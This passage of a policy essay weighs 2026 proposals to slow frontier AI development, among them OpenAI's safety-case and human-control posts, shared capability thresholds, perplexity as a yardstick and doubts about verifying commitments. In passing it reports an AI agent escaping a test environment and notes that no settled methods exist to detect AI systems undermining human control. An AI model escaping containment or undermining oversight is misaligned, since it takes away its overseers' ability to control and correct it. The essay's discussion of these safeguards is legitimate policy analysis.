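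The US Treasury objected, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). That is a strong argument against the United States stopping alone, but a much weaker one against the letter, which asked for an international effort because no country wants to slow down by itself.

OpenAI went further than the letter in two posts that autumn. On 28 September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that "structured safety documentation should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI described making this documentation a full safety case as an aspiration. On 30 November, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way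 that gives up human control, and that every frontier laboratory should be willing to make the same commitment.

The second post contains two principles: there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and going beyond each capability threshold "should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place". OpenAI argued that the rules had to be shared so that cautious companies would not fall behind. It cited its decision in September to pause training and testing of its most capable models, "at a real competitive cost", after an AI agent escaped a test environment.

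If companies adopted the second principle, it would be stricter than the pledge. They would share thresholds instead of each choosing their own, and a developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before proceeding, so a company in doubt would have to stop. But the post does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules, as Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The education writer Stephen Downes thought the proposal amounted to no limits at all (Downes, 2026, *People must remain in control of the future*). That is too harsh on the principle, but it fairly describes what the proposal would require of anyone today.

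OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. If a model assigns the correct next word a typical probability of 1 in 8, its perplexity is 8, and a lower score means better prediction. Companies could compare scores if they used the same test text and counted words the same way. But perplexity measures general ability rather than danger, so two models with the same score could differ greatly in how well they attack computer systems, depending on their later training. It also does not measure a company's safeguards. OpenAI would tie the first threshold to whether people can still monitor what models do, which is closer to the risk but harder to measure.

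Ajeya Cotra of METR, writing in a personal capacity, doubted that anybody was ready to verify such commitments. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she argued that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies may have trained their models to do well on the existing tests. She supported outside evaluation, but feared that people were talking about "verifying" and "auditing" before the science could support it. Her objection also applies to the EU Code, since the AI Office has to judge companies' evidence, but it is more damaging to a shared limit that depends on rivals trusting each other's results.

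Shared limits may also violate antitrust law, since competitors would be agreeing to hold back their products. The Seoul pledge carries less of this risk because each company sets its own threshold and decides alone whether to stop.
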